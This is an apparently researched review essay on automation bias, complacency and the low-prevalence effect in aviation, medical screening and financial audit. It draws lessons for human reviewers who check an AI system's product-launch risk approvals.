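Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs to test the expectation that two people watching the same system catch more problems than one person does. In each pair, one student flew and both were responsible for monitoring. The co-pilot also did multiplication exercises to stand in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

Pairs did no better than individuals on either type of error. Across the whole experiment, crews missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" next to each one made a significant difference. Students who were taught about omission and commission errors followed fewer wrong instructions than those with ordinary training (2.59 compared with 3.84), but they missed just as many unannounced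 events.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) linked automation bias to a general human tendency to avoid mental effort. The experiment compared people working alone with two-person crews, but with 48 crews of each size, it could have missed a small benefit from the second person. Pilots working in pairs in a NASA simulator also showed automation bias, but that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

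*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) suggests that a second person adds so little because of social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. People who shared the monitoring with a partner cross-checked the automation less often than people working alone and found 25% fewer of its failures. Even the pair's combined result was no better than one person's.

But it happened only when participants expected the researchers to evaluate the team as a whole. When they expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and pairs then did better than individuals. This is good evidence that the problem was a lack of effort, and that two people can catch more than one if each has a reason to try.

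People may loaf alongside machines too. *The Psychologist* describes an experiment in which Dietlind Helene Cymek and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin had 42 students look for scratches, cracks and soldering faults in pictures of circuit boards. Pinker reports in *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?* that people who worked alongside a robot were less likely to focus on details than people who worked alone. A reviewer who knows that an AI has already looked at a launch is in a similar position.

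### Complacency and automation bias as problems of attention

Researchers had usually studied complacency and automation bias separately. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a single model centered on attention.

On this account, people check less because they have several jobs to do and limited attention. When one job is automated and seems to be going well, they attend to the others, which will suffer if neglected. The automation usually works, so nothing prompts them to look back. When it finally fails, a person who isn't looking makes an omission error, while a person who reads the machine's advice but gives little attention to the evidence against it makes a commission error.

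This fits the 1993 result, in which complacency appeared only when people had other tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not eliminate it. Experience alone therefore won't protect a company's senior reviewers from complacency, especially if they are also its busiest.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) question the usual explanation that people trust machines too much. They argue that terms like "over-reliance" can misdescribe the causes and lead organisations to choose the wrong remedy, typically training or new procedures. Skitka's results partly support this, because training about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. If a reviewer misses problems because of a heavy workload, training them to trust AI less won't help them find more.

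Most of the early experiments used simple automation, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with AI tools and that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The report's main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI.

In the experiment *Bias in the Loop* (2025), some participants only had to mark a wrong label as wrong, while others also had to correct it. The extra work led people to make fewer corrections and leave more wrong labels in place. Yet their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, because they also changed fewer labels that were already right.

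A small deterrent to overruling the AI can therefore improve accuracy when both kinds of error matter equally. They rarely do in a product risk review, because a false approval may injure someone while a false alarm may cause a week's delay. If approving takes one click and objecting takes a page of explanation, the company has wrongly put the deterrent on objecting.

Attitudes toward AI also mattered. People with more negative views made more unnecessary corrections but were still more accurate overall, because they let fewer wrong labels through. This finding is weaker than the one about effort because more than half of the participants did not answer the survey about attitudes.

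### Rare faults are easier to miss

Even people who are looking for faults miss a larger share of them when faults are rare. This is called the low-prevalence effect. A proofreader will catch most of the typos on a page full of them, but may miss the only typo in a 300-page book.

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In a simulated baggage check described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when researchers cut the proportion of bags with a target from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of cases or fewer. Expertise offers little protection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the effect in trained radiologists and US airport screeners. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t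 Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found that expert mammographers missed far more cancers in everyday screening than when the same cancers appeared in a set where half the cases had cancer.

Real screening jobs are harder than most of the experiments because targets are rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the proportion of targets well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

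Researchers disagree about why people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. People might give up each search sooner when they rarely find anything, or get so used to answering "nothing there" that they do it automatically. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues against early quitting, at least for searches of changing displays, and proposes that an item has to stand out more before people register it as a target when targets are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering, which would make the effect another problem of attention.

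The effect is also hard to eliminate. One team tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and telling people how they had done. That remedy also produced more false alarms.

All of this evidence comes from visual search, which differs from reading a product proposal, so the effect could be larger or smaller in product review. But any effect would be worst for the people who check an AI reviewer's approvals, because routing cases by the AI's decision makes harmful launches rarest in that group.

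Suppose 36 of 1,800 monthly launches (2%) are harmful, and the AI flags 90% of those without raising any false alarms. People who review the flagged launches find a harmful one every time, while those who check the nearly 1,770 approved launches are looking for about four, or roughly 0.2%. If the AI improves and flags 99% of harmful launches, only one will be among the approved launches every two or three months.

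### When skipping a check is reasonable

A person may skip checking because they have worked out that it isn't worth it, rather than because they are careless or tired, as the explanations so far suggest.

Suppose an AI reviewer has approved a launch and a person is deciding whether to check the decision. Let *p* be the AI's error rate, *s* the share of errors that a check finds, *L* the cost of a miss, and *c* the cost of checking. A check prevents the loss only if the AI was wrong and the check finds the error, which has a probability of *p* × *s*. Checking therefore pays when

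*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a check takes one hour and finds 60% of errors, and each missed error leads to 40 hours of meetings and repair work for the reviewer. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, a check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 40 = 1.2 hours, slightly more than the hour it takes. If the AI improves and its error rate falls to 0.5%, a check saves only 0.12 hours, or about seven minutes, so a reviewer who still spends an hour checking each case loses time on average.

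The calculation changes when it includes users' time. If a miss takes up 4,000 hours of their time, perhaps because 4,000 people each spend an hour dealing with a leaked phone number, then checking is still worth 12 hours at an error rate of 0.5%.

| AI's error rate | Value of a one-hour check to the reviewer | Value of the same check to users |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 hours | 120 hours |
| 0.5% | 0.12 hours | 12 hours |
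| 0.05% | 0.012 hours | 1.2 hours |

Checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only until the error rate falls below about 4.2%, but it remains worthwhile for users until the rate falls below about 0.04%. Between those two rates, a sensible reviewer who considers only their own time will stop checking even though it is still well worth doing.

The gap is large for a company of Meta's size. With 1,800 launches a month and an error rate of 0.5%, the AI makes nine errors a month. Checking every launch takes 1,800 hours and catches five or six of those errors, which saves the reviewers about 216 hours and users about 21,600.

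These numbers are invented, and two of the simplifications matter. The low-prevalence effect suggests that *s* will fall as errors become rarer. If it halves to 0.3, a check at the 0.5% error rate is worth six hours to users, which still justifies the time it takes, but only 0.06 hours to the reviewer. The error rate also varies between launches. An AI that is wrong 0.5% of the time on average might be wrong 10% of the time on unfamiliar features, and checking those would be worth 2.4 hours even to a self-interested reviewer. But the reviewer has to know which launches have such features, and may have to rely on the AI to identify them.

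Skitka's flight experiment can't separate inattention from a sensible lack of interest. Her students thought the aid was wrong nearly a fifth of the time, and a check took only a glance, so they seem to have checked far too little. But they were taking part for course credit and lost nothing by missing a gauge, and with *L* at zero, no check is worth making.

Experiments that vary the reward come closer to separating the effect of incentives from the effect of rarity. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the researchers distributed rewards unequally between targets, so incentives matter. But how often a target appeared affected performance more than the reward did. A company that made its reviewers bear more of the consequences of a miss would probably get more checking, but the reviewers would still miss a larger share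 of rare harms than of common ones.

### How product review compares with a cockpit

People reduce their checking most when they have other work to do, the machine performs steadily, its errors are rare, checking takes effort, other people seem to be checking too, and missing an error has little consequence for the checker.

Product reviewers share several of these conditions with pilots. They have other work, and the number of launches is rising. If the AI is good, errors should be rare, and a reviewer who sees approval after approval turn out fine has little reason to look harder at the next one. Reviewers also share responsibility, probably with more people than pilots do. A product team may assume the experts who oversee the system would have caught a serious problem, while the experts assume the team knows its own product.

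The main advantage of product review is that reviewers have time to look. In Skitka's simulation, a gauge that went into the red returned to normal after ten seconds, and anyone looking elsewhere lost the chance to respond. A product proposal stays on the screen for as long as the reviewer wants. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance experiments, where the signal is brief, and medical screening, where the image remains until the expert moves on. Experts still miss rare targets in screening, so having time to look doesn't guarantee that people will use it.

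Checking is much harder in a product review, however. The students in Skitka's experiment could compare the aid's instructions with gauges that were always right, but a product reviewer has nothing that reliable and works largely from the product team's description and the AI's summary of it. Getting independent evidence could take hours of reading code or talking to engineers. In the formula, *c* is much higher and *s* is probably lower.

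Product reviewers also get slower feedback than pilots. A pilot who overlooks a fault will often find out during the flight, but a reviewer may not learn of a false approval for months. Reviewers may therefore come to believe that the AI's error rate is lower than it is, and check less than even their own interests would justify.

The largest difference between pilots and product reviewers is who suffers when they miss a problem. A pilot is aboard the aircraft, so a crash harms the pilot at least as much as any passenger. A product reviewer is often not among the people a bad launch harms, and may have changed jobs by the time anyone traces the harm back to the review.

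## What happened when clinicians were given machine advice?

Like product reviewers, doctors usually have time to examine the evidence, and someone else suffers if they miss something. They have also used computer advice for decades, so researchers have had many chances to study what happens when the advice is wrong.

Machine advice improves clinicians' average performance in most of these studies. It also causes some mistakes they would have avoided alone, and experience seems to reduce that effect but not remove it. The strongest favourable result comes from breast screening in Sweden, where an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram.

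### Wrong advice and changed minds

In 2012 Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published a systematic review of automation bias, which Goddard sets out in full in her thesis. The review covers 74 studies, selected from 13,821 papers.

Four of the healthcare studies were similar enough to combine. In each, some clinicians saw faulty computer output and others judged the same cases without it. Three were about electrocardiograms, which trace the heart's electrical activity, and in the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in drug orders. Clinicians made errors in 54% of decisions with the faulty output and 42% without it. Pooling the studies, Goddard estimated that faulty output made an error 26% more likely, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) of 11% to 44%.

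Clinicians got 42% of these cases wrong without any advice, so most of the errors they made with bad advice would probably have happened anyway.

Researchers can isolate the effect better by counting negative consultations, in which a clinician has the right answer, consults the system and switches to a wrong one. Goddard found four studies that reported these, at rates of 6% to 11% of cases. In the two studies for which she reports both benefits and harms, the benefits were larger. In one, clinicians switched from a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 12% of cases and from right to wrong in 6%. In the other, correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though 7% of answers went from right to wrong. These studies didn't control for people changing their minds on their own, so the system may not have caused every switch.

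### When the software marks nothing

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram so that the person reading it doesn't overlook them. In a British trial of one such tool, 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without the marks, and the marks made no significant difference on average.

The tool had missed few cancers in that trial, so Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues set up a harder test in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). They gave 20 of the readers 60 new cases, including 30 cancers. The tool had missed 20 of the cancers, marking either only the wrong area or nothing.

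The readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for further tests, compared with 76% in the original trial. The new cancers might just have been harder to see, so 19 other readers judged the same cases without the marks, and they recalled 68% of the women with cancer.

| What the software did with the cancer | Recalled by readers with marks | Recalled by readers without marks |
|---|---|---|
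| Marked it (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only another area (11 cancers) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cancers) | 21% | 46% |

The gap was widest for cancers on images with no marks. The tool usually marked something, even on healthy women, so an unmarked image was unusual and may have seemed reassuring. Some readers may have stopped searching early. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that others noticed an abnormality but dismissed it because the tool hadn't marked it, although its makers had designed it only to point out abnormalities, not to judge them.

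The two groups of readers weren't randomly assigned, because the researchers planned the second study only after seeing the first result. Readers with marks also did worse on cancers the tool had marked correctly, and wrongly recalled fewer healthy women, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the gap was 9 points for correctly marked cancers and 25 for unmarked ones. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images, but leaving them out only reduced the gap for unmarked cancers to 21 points (33% with marks against 54% without).

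Ten of the readers who saw the tool's marks filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Five thought the marks had been more useful than in the original trial because fewer were distracting, but the tool had missed two-thirds of the cancers, about twice its usual share. A product team could easily make the same mistake about an AI reviewer that has stopped raising concerns.

The same researchers later reanalysed the original trial to see whether the average had hidden opposite effects. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) measured each reader's unaided skill as the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy women recalled. The marks improved the 44 weaker readers' performance on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, but the six best readers did 14.5 points worse with the marks on the 15 hardest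 cancers.

The second result is weak evidence. The researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the data, and the confidence interval runs from 3.4 to 25.7 points. They also picked the six best readers by their unaided scores, which probably included some luck, so those readers might have done worse the next time even without the marks. Povyakalo and colleagues think this had little influence, because readers' skill scores were only weakly related to the share of cancers they caught.

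A more reliable finding is that the software did worse on the cases readers also found difficult, where they most needed help. It correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones.

### How much does experience protect?

More recent systems give a verdict as well as marks. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image carried a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

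When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%. Dratsch said in RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* that the effect on very experienced radiologists was surprising.

These falls overstate the harm, because they compare wrong advice with right advice instead of with no advice. Correct suggestions probably raised the 80% figure, and the 12 cases with wrong suggestions may have been harder. Even so, it's hard to believe that practising radiologists would have rated only a fifth of those cases correctly on their own.

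In a pathology experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images without AI advice. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images with an AI's estimates beside them. About half of the AI's estimates were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors.

The AI made the experts more accurate on average. Their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown.

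The results were less favourable around the threshold for one kind of DNA test, which needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. Experts who followed the AI's advice moved their estimates across that threshold to the correct side in 29 cases and to the wrong side in 38. An AI reviewer's risk scores could likewise bring people's estimates closer to the truth on average while pushing more launches to the wrong side of an approval threshold.

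Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, which is 38 of the 560 estimates. The rate must have been higher among estimates where the AI was wrong, since correct advice can't mislead people in this way. But no group made a second estimate without the AI, and some experts might have changed a correct estimate to a wrong one anyway, because people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice.

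The experiment also measured anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have been shown. On average, experts ended up about halfway between their own first estimate and the AI's. An expert who first said 20% and then saw the AI's 40% would typically settle near 30%, which is over the threshold.

Moving halfway towards an adviser's estimate is sensible if the adviser is as good as you are. But experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, though not as far. The countdown made them rely on the AI more. There were 19 wrong crossings both with and without the countdown, but the average error in those cases was 28 points with it and 19 without.

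More experienced experts relied on the AI less, which fits the mammography result. Experts were more confident in their answers with the AI, and they relied on it more when they felt confident. A reviewer's confidence in an AI-assisted decision is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer has checked it.

### Advice from language models

A language model can explain its advice and answer questions about it, which might make its mistakes easier to spot or more persuasive. There is less evidence on this than on images.

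Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases, against 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access evidently disregarded much of the advice GPT-4 could have given them, or didn't know how to get it. GPT-4 is an old model now, but a better model won't help much if its users don't use its advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient-care tasks.

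Other studies deliberately gave people faulty advice or examined what they did when advice was wrong. Sánchez reports a trial in which a language model's errors misled doctors despite their training in AI literacy. He places it among the smaller or less rigorous studies and considers the size of such effects unsettled. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their chances of making the right decision, while incorrect advice lowered their accuracy below what they achieved with no advice.

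*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested whether seeing a model's reasoning helps doctors find its mistakes in diagnosing rare blood diseases. After a misleading answer from the model, doctors' own answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the reasoning didn't help. The estimates are very imprecise, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio that runs from 6 to more than 5,800. The measure also groups unchanged answers with worse ones, even though a doctor who keeps a correct answer after bad advice has done well.

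The most encouraging trial involved general cardiologists working with AMIE, a medical language model from Google. According to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, the cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. They usually caught these errors, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as assuming a patient's sex, which a doctor with the record open can check in seconds. A product reviewer could check an invented fact about a feature in the same way, but could not catch an omitted risk that way.

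### Do doctors lose skill?

Even a doctor who uses good advice well may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence of such deskilling is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of quality is the share of examinations that find at least one. Sánchez reports that after doctors had begun to use AI routinely, this share fell by about a fifth in examinations without AI, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

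The study compared examinations before and after AI was introduced, without randomly assigning some doctors to work without it. Other changes over that period, including changes in the patients, could therefore have contributed. Detection rates vary widely between groups of patients and doctors. In two randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy that Sánchez describes, the rates without AI were 20.3% and 40.4%. A modest change in who came for an examination could account for much of a six-point fall.

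Even if the fall was real, it might not be a loss of skill. Doctors used to an AI pointing out adenomas may have looked less carefully when it was off, and a few weeks without it might have restored the habit of looking carefully. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months, then test both groups without it, and test them again later.

The harm also depends on how often doctors have to work unaided. In the same two trials, AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other, so a doctor who always has it may find more adenomas despite losing some skill. Any loss of skill matters more if people have to check the AI or take over when it fails, as Bainbridge warned about automated plants. Gitau makes a similar argument in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) about pathologists who leave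 routine samples to an AI, but does not measure the effect.

### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence for giving AI a role in routing comes from MASAI, a randomised trial within Sweden's breast screening programme that assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal practice. In the other group, an AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

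This cut the number of readings by 44%. Using one reader instead of two for every mammogram would have cut it by 50%, so a 44% cut implies that roughly 12% of mammograms still had two.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. These cancers are screening's closest equivalent to a false approval, although some will have started growing only after the screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, and Sánchez gives the detection figures from an earlier analysis.

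| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In one trial, screening with AI found 29% more cancers with far less work and no increase in false alarms.

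The trial didn't establish that AI-supported mammography screening reduces interval cancers, though headlines suggested a stronger result. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported a 12% reduction, the trial's central estimate, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that interval cancers didn't rise by more than 20%, and it showed this.

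It is also unclear how much the extra detection will benefit patients. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have gone undetected for at least two years. Finding them early may save lives later, but some might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis. The interval cancers in the AI group included fewer large and aggressive tumours, though Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

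### Why the routing worked

In MASAI, AI scores determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, but at least one read every mammogram. Suppose an AI gives low scores to 10 out of 100 cancers, and the single radiologist reading those mammograms catches six. The low scores then lead to at most four missed cancers, compared with all ten if nobody read those mammograms.

The single reader had few cancers to find and worked without a colleague, and so might well have become less careful. The trial doesn't rule this out, but it does show that gains elsewhere made up for any resulting losses.

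The AI also had a narrow task, because mammograms are all the same kind of picture. Its developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 of them, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*. The routing almost certainly reduced the work, but the highlighted areas may explain much of the increase in cancers detected, and the trial tested both together.

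For a company, the closest equivalent would be to have one expert review low-risk launches and two review the rest. MASAI provides little evidence about a system in which nobody reviews the low-risk launches. A better medical comparison is an AI that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a specialist. In a 900-person trial described by Sánchez, it caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. Those results met the targets set with the FDA, but the system checks only one kind of image for one disease.

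### What carries over to product review

Clinicians tended to follow wrong machine advice on heart tracings, mammograms, tissue samples and written diagnoses, so product safety reviewers probably would too. The size of the effect may differ, because researchers usually included far more machine errors in their tests than a working system would make.

Medicine's main advantage for studying machine advice is that the correct diagnosis often becomes known later. Once a biopsy confirms a cancer, or two years pass without a cancer being found, researchers can score the reader, the AI and the two together. Without those later diagnoses, the MASAI trial could have shown that AI reduced the work by 44%, but not whether it was safe.

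These answers aren't perfect. Gitau points out that diagnosing myeloma, a blood cancer, depends partly on whether at least 10% of cells in the bone marrow are of a certain type, and that experts can disagree about which cells to count. But even a disputed diagnosis is about a particular patient and sample.

A harmful product launch often leaves nothing so definite. Suppose an app starts showing teenagers' approximate locations to friends of friends. Among millions of users, a few dozen might be followed or harassed over the next year. Some will tell nobody, and others will tell a school or the police, who may not know that the app has changed. By then the company will have altered the feature several times and launched many others. Even if someone notices a rise in harassment, it will be hard to tell which launch caused it or whether a better review would have prevented it.

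At 1,800 reviews a month, Meta would take about five years to review as many launches as there were women in the MASAI trial, so it would have enough cases. But it would lack a reliable way to tell which approved launches were harmful.

Even in medicine, someone has to collect the outcomes needed to check a model's predictions. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model assigned the higher risk to the right patient only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Routine use had not exposed the problem. The researchers could find it because they knew which patients had developed sepsis, but a company has no equivalent list of harmful launches unless it compiles one.

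## What does financial audit show about relying on automated judgement?

Auditors check whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. Like product safety reviewers, they often don't find out whether their judgements were right. Many of the figures they check are estimates, such as how much a bank will lose on bad loans, and an estimate may have no objectively correct answer.

Auditing resembles product risk review in other ways. Auditors rely heavily on documents from the company they are checking, whose managers want a clean result by a fixed date. Serious fraud is rare, so an oddity in the figures usually has an innocent explanation, and somebody has to sign off at the end. But auditors have the advantage of belonging to an outside firm whose work a regulator may inspect, whereas product reviewers usually work for the company that wants to launch the product.

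In experiments, auditors have sometimes questioned an automated tool's work too little and sometimes disregarded good evidence because it came from an AI.

### Ignoring the AI's objection

In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) found that auditors gave less weight to evidence against a client's estimate when that evidence came from their firm's AI system instead of a human specialist. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail.

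The researchers asked 170 auditors from the four largest firms to imagine they were running the audit of a bank. The audit firm's figures suggested that the bank had set aside too little for bad loans, overstating its earnings by $28 million. The bank and the firm disagreed about the value of the property securing the loans. The bank had consulted only the two most aggressive of three price indices, and it preferred not to change its figure. Each auditor then proposed an adjustment.

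Some auditors learned that the audit firm's figures came from its human valuation specialists, and others that they came from an AI system called Amadeus. The evidence was otherwise identical. The researchers also varied whether the bank's method was a systematic update from market data or the judgement of its loan officers and credit analysts.

| How the bank made its estimate | Average adjustment when human specialists disagreed | Average adjustment when the AI disagreed |
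|---|---|---|
| Systematically, from market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| By staff judgement | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

When the bank's method looked rigorous, auditors corrected 71% of the gap if the objection came from human specialists but only 40% if it came from the AI. The source of the objection made no significant difference when the method was plainly subjective.

The finding about the bank's method is uncertain because it depends on excluding 29 auditors who later got basic facts about the case wrong. With them included, the method no longer significantly changed how much weight auditors gave the AI's evidence. The case also had no correct answer, so a smaller adjustment wasn't necessarily a mistake. But the researchers had described the two sources as equally accurate and reliable, which makes it hard to justify treating them so differently.

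Suppose an AI reviewer warns that a feature exposes teenagers' locations, and the product team replies with a tidy document of usage data it selected itself. The audit evidence suggests that a human reviewer might side with the team more readily than if a colleague had raised the same concern.

Auditors may discount AI-supported advice partly because they doubt their own abilities. Moone (2026), in *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*, describes two experiments with experienced auditors in the Netherlands. Those who wrote about their weakest professional skills before working on an audit case discounted good AI-supported advice more heavily than those who wrote about their strongest. Moone gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. The researchers think auditors feel threatened when their firm starts to prize skills they lack, and defend themselves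 by dismissing the advice. A company that tells its senior reviewers to catch up on AI could have the same problem.

### Trusting the tool too much

Peters (2022), in *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism*, found that auditors were less sceptical of work by an automated tool than of the same work by a member of their team. Peters's summary doesn't give the size of the difference, but it reports no evidence that using the tool made auditors less vigilant in their next task.

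NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) describes a data analytics experiment that didn't involve AI. In it, 173 auditors read about a software test that had found a possible sign of fraud in a company's sales figures. When the scenario said they had developed the test themselves, 54% wanted more work done and took the matter to their boss or the company's management, compared with 26% when it said they had inherited the test from someone else.

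The researchers think people feel less ownership of a test they didn't develop, and so act less on what it finds. If that is right, people will also tend to act less on an AI reviewer's warnings, because those who receive them almost never built the reviewer.

A third group inherited the test along with a memo explaining how its developer had made it, and 34% followed up. NC State calls this a substantial improvement. But if the three groups were about the same size, the difference of eight percentage points is only about five auditors, so the memo's benefit is much less certain than the harm from inheriting the test.

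### What decides which mistake they make?

How a firm describes its tool seems to affect auditors' judgement. In an experiment by Ulla and Commerford, experienced auditors assessed a patent's value with help from an algorithm. Gies Business' *Study: Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises* (2025) reports that they relied more on an algorithm that learned from new information than on a fixed one, especially when the value was hard to predict. Another experiment, described in Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment*, suggests that a tool's apparent sophistication can bias auditors through a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality improves people's opinion of unrelated ones.

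How hard the auditor thinks may also matter. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, argue that auditors who aren't thinking deeply use the source of the evidence, human or machine, as a shortcut. That would explain why identical evidence can have different effects, but it doesn't predict whether the shortcut will favour the machine.

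A simpler explanation for all three results is that auditors tend to follow a machine when it saves them trouble and discount it when it causes trouble. In the bank experiment, accepting the AI's evidence meant a dispute with the client. In the fraud experiment, acting on the test's warning meant more work and an awkward conversation. Accepting a tool's finished work, as in Peters's study, usually leaves less to do. None of these experiments was designed to test this explanation, and convenience can't fully explain the results, because auditors in the bank experiment stood up to the client more when a human specialist, rather than the AI, had objected.

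If convenience does play a large part, both mistakes will push product reviews toward false approvals. Reviewers will tend to accept the AI's approvals because that lets everyone move on, and to find reasons to dismiss its warnings because a warning means a delay and an argument with the product team.

### What regulators have found

For its *Thematic Review* (2025), the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), asked the six largest audit firms how they approve and monitor automated tools. None formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. They mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically for licensing purposes. One firm reported usage against targets, which would show whether auditors had adopted a tool but not whether it helped them.

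Before releasing a centrally approved tool, all six firms checked that it worked as intended and gave reliable output, though only two used approval forms that explicitly recorded its limitations or restrictions on its use. Such tests can show that a tool flags the right transactions, but not whether auditors then follow up, which is where the auditors in the fraud experiment fell short.

The firms answered the FRC's questions in 2024, so they may measure more now. At that time, they used generative AI only for things such as chatbots that helped staff work faster.

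In March 2026, the FRC published guidance on AI tools that do more of the audit itself. *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (FRC, 2026) describes it as the first such guidance from any audit regulator and says it was not a response to known failures in audit quality. The absence of known failures is only mildly reassuring, because firms that don't measure a tool's effect on quality are unlikely to notice if it does harm.

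The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) warns of automation bias and lists omissions among the faults to expect from language models. It lets firms decide how closely people should check each tool, and illustrates the choice with two hypothetical examples.

In one, a language model summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings and points out what might matter to the audit. Auditors still have to read the minutes themselves. The summary can direct their attention and perhaps include something they would have missed, and anything it omits is still in the minutes they read. The firm considered dropping this requirement but decided that current models might not be consistent enough.

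In the other example, an AI reads a company's sales contracts and gives each one a risk score, and auditors test those that score above a threshold. Nobody checks the scores individually. The firm relies on its tests of the tool before release, on the tool to refer uncertain cases to a person, and on auditors to notice if the overall results don't fit what they know about the company.

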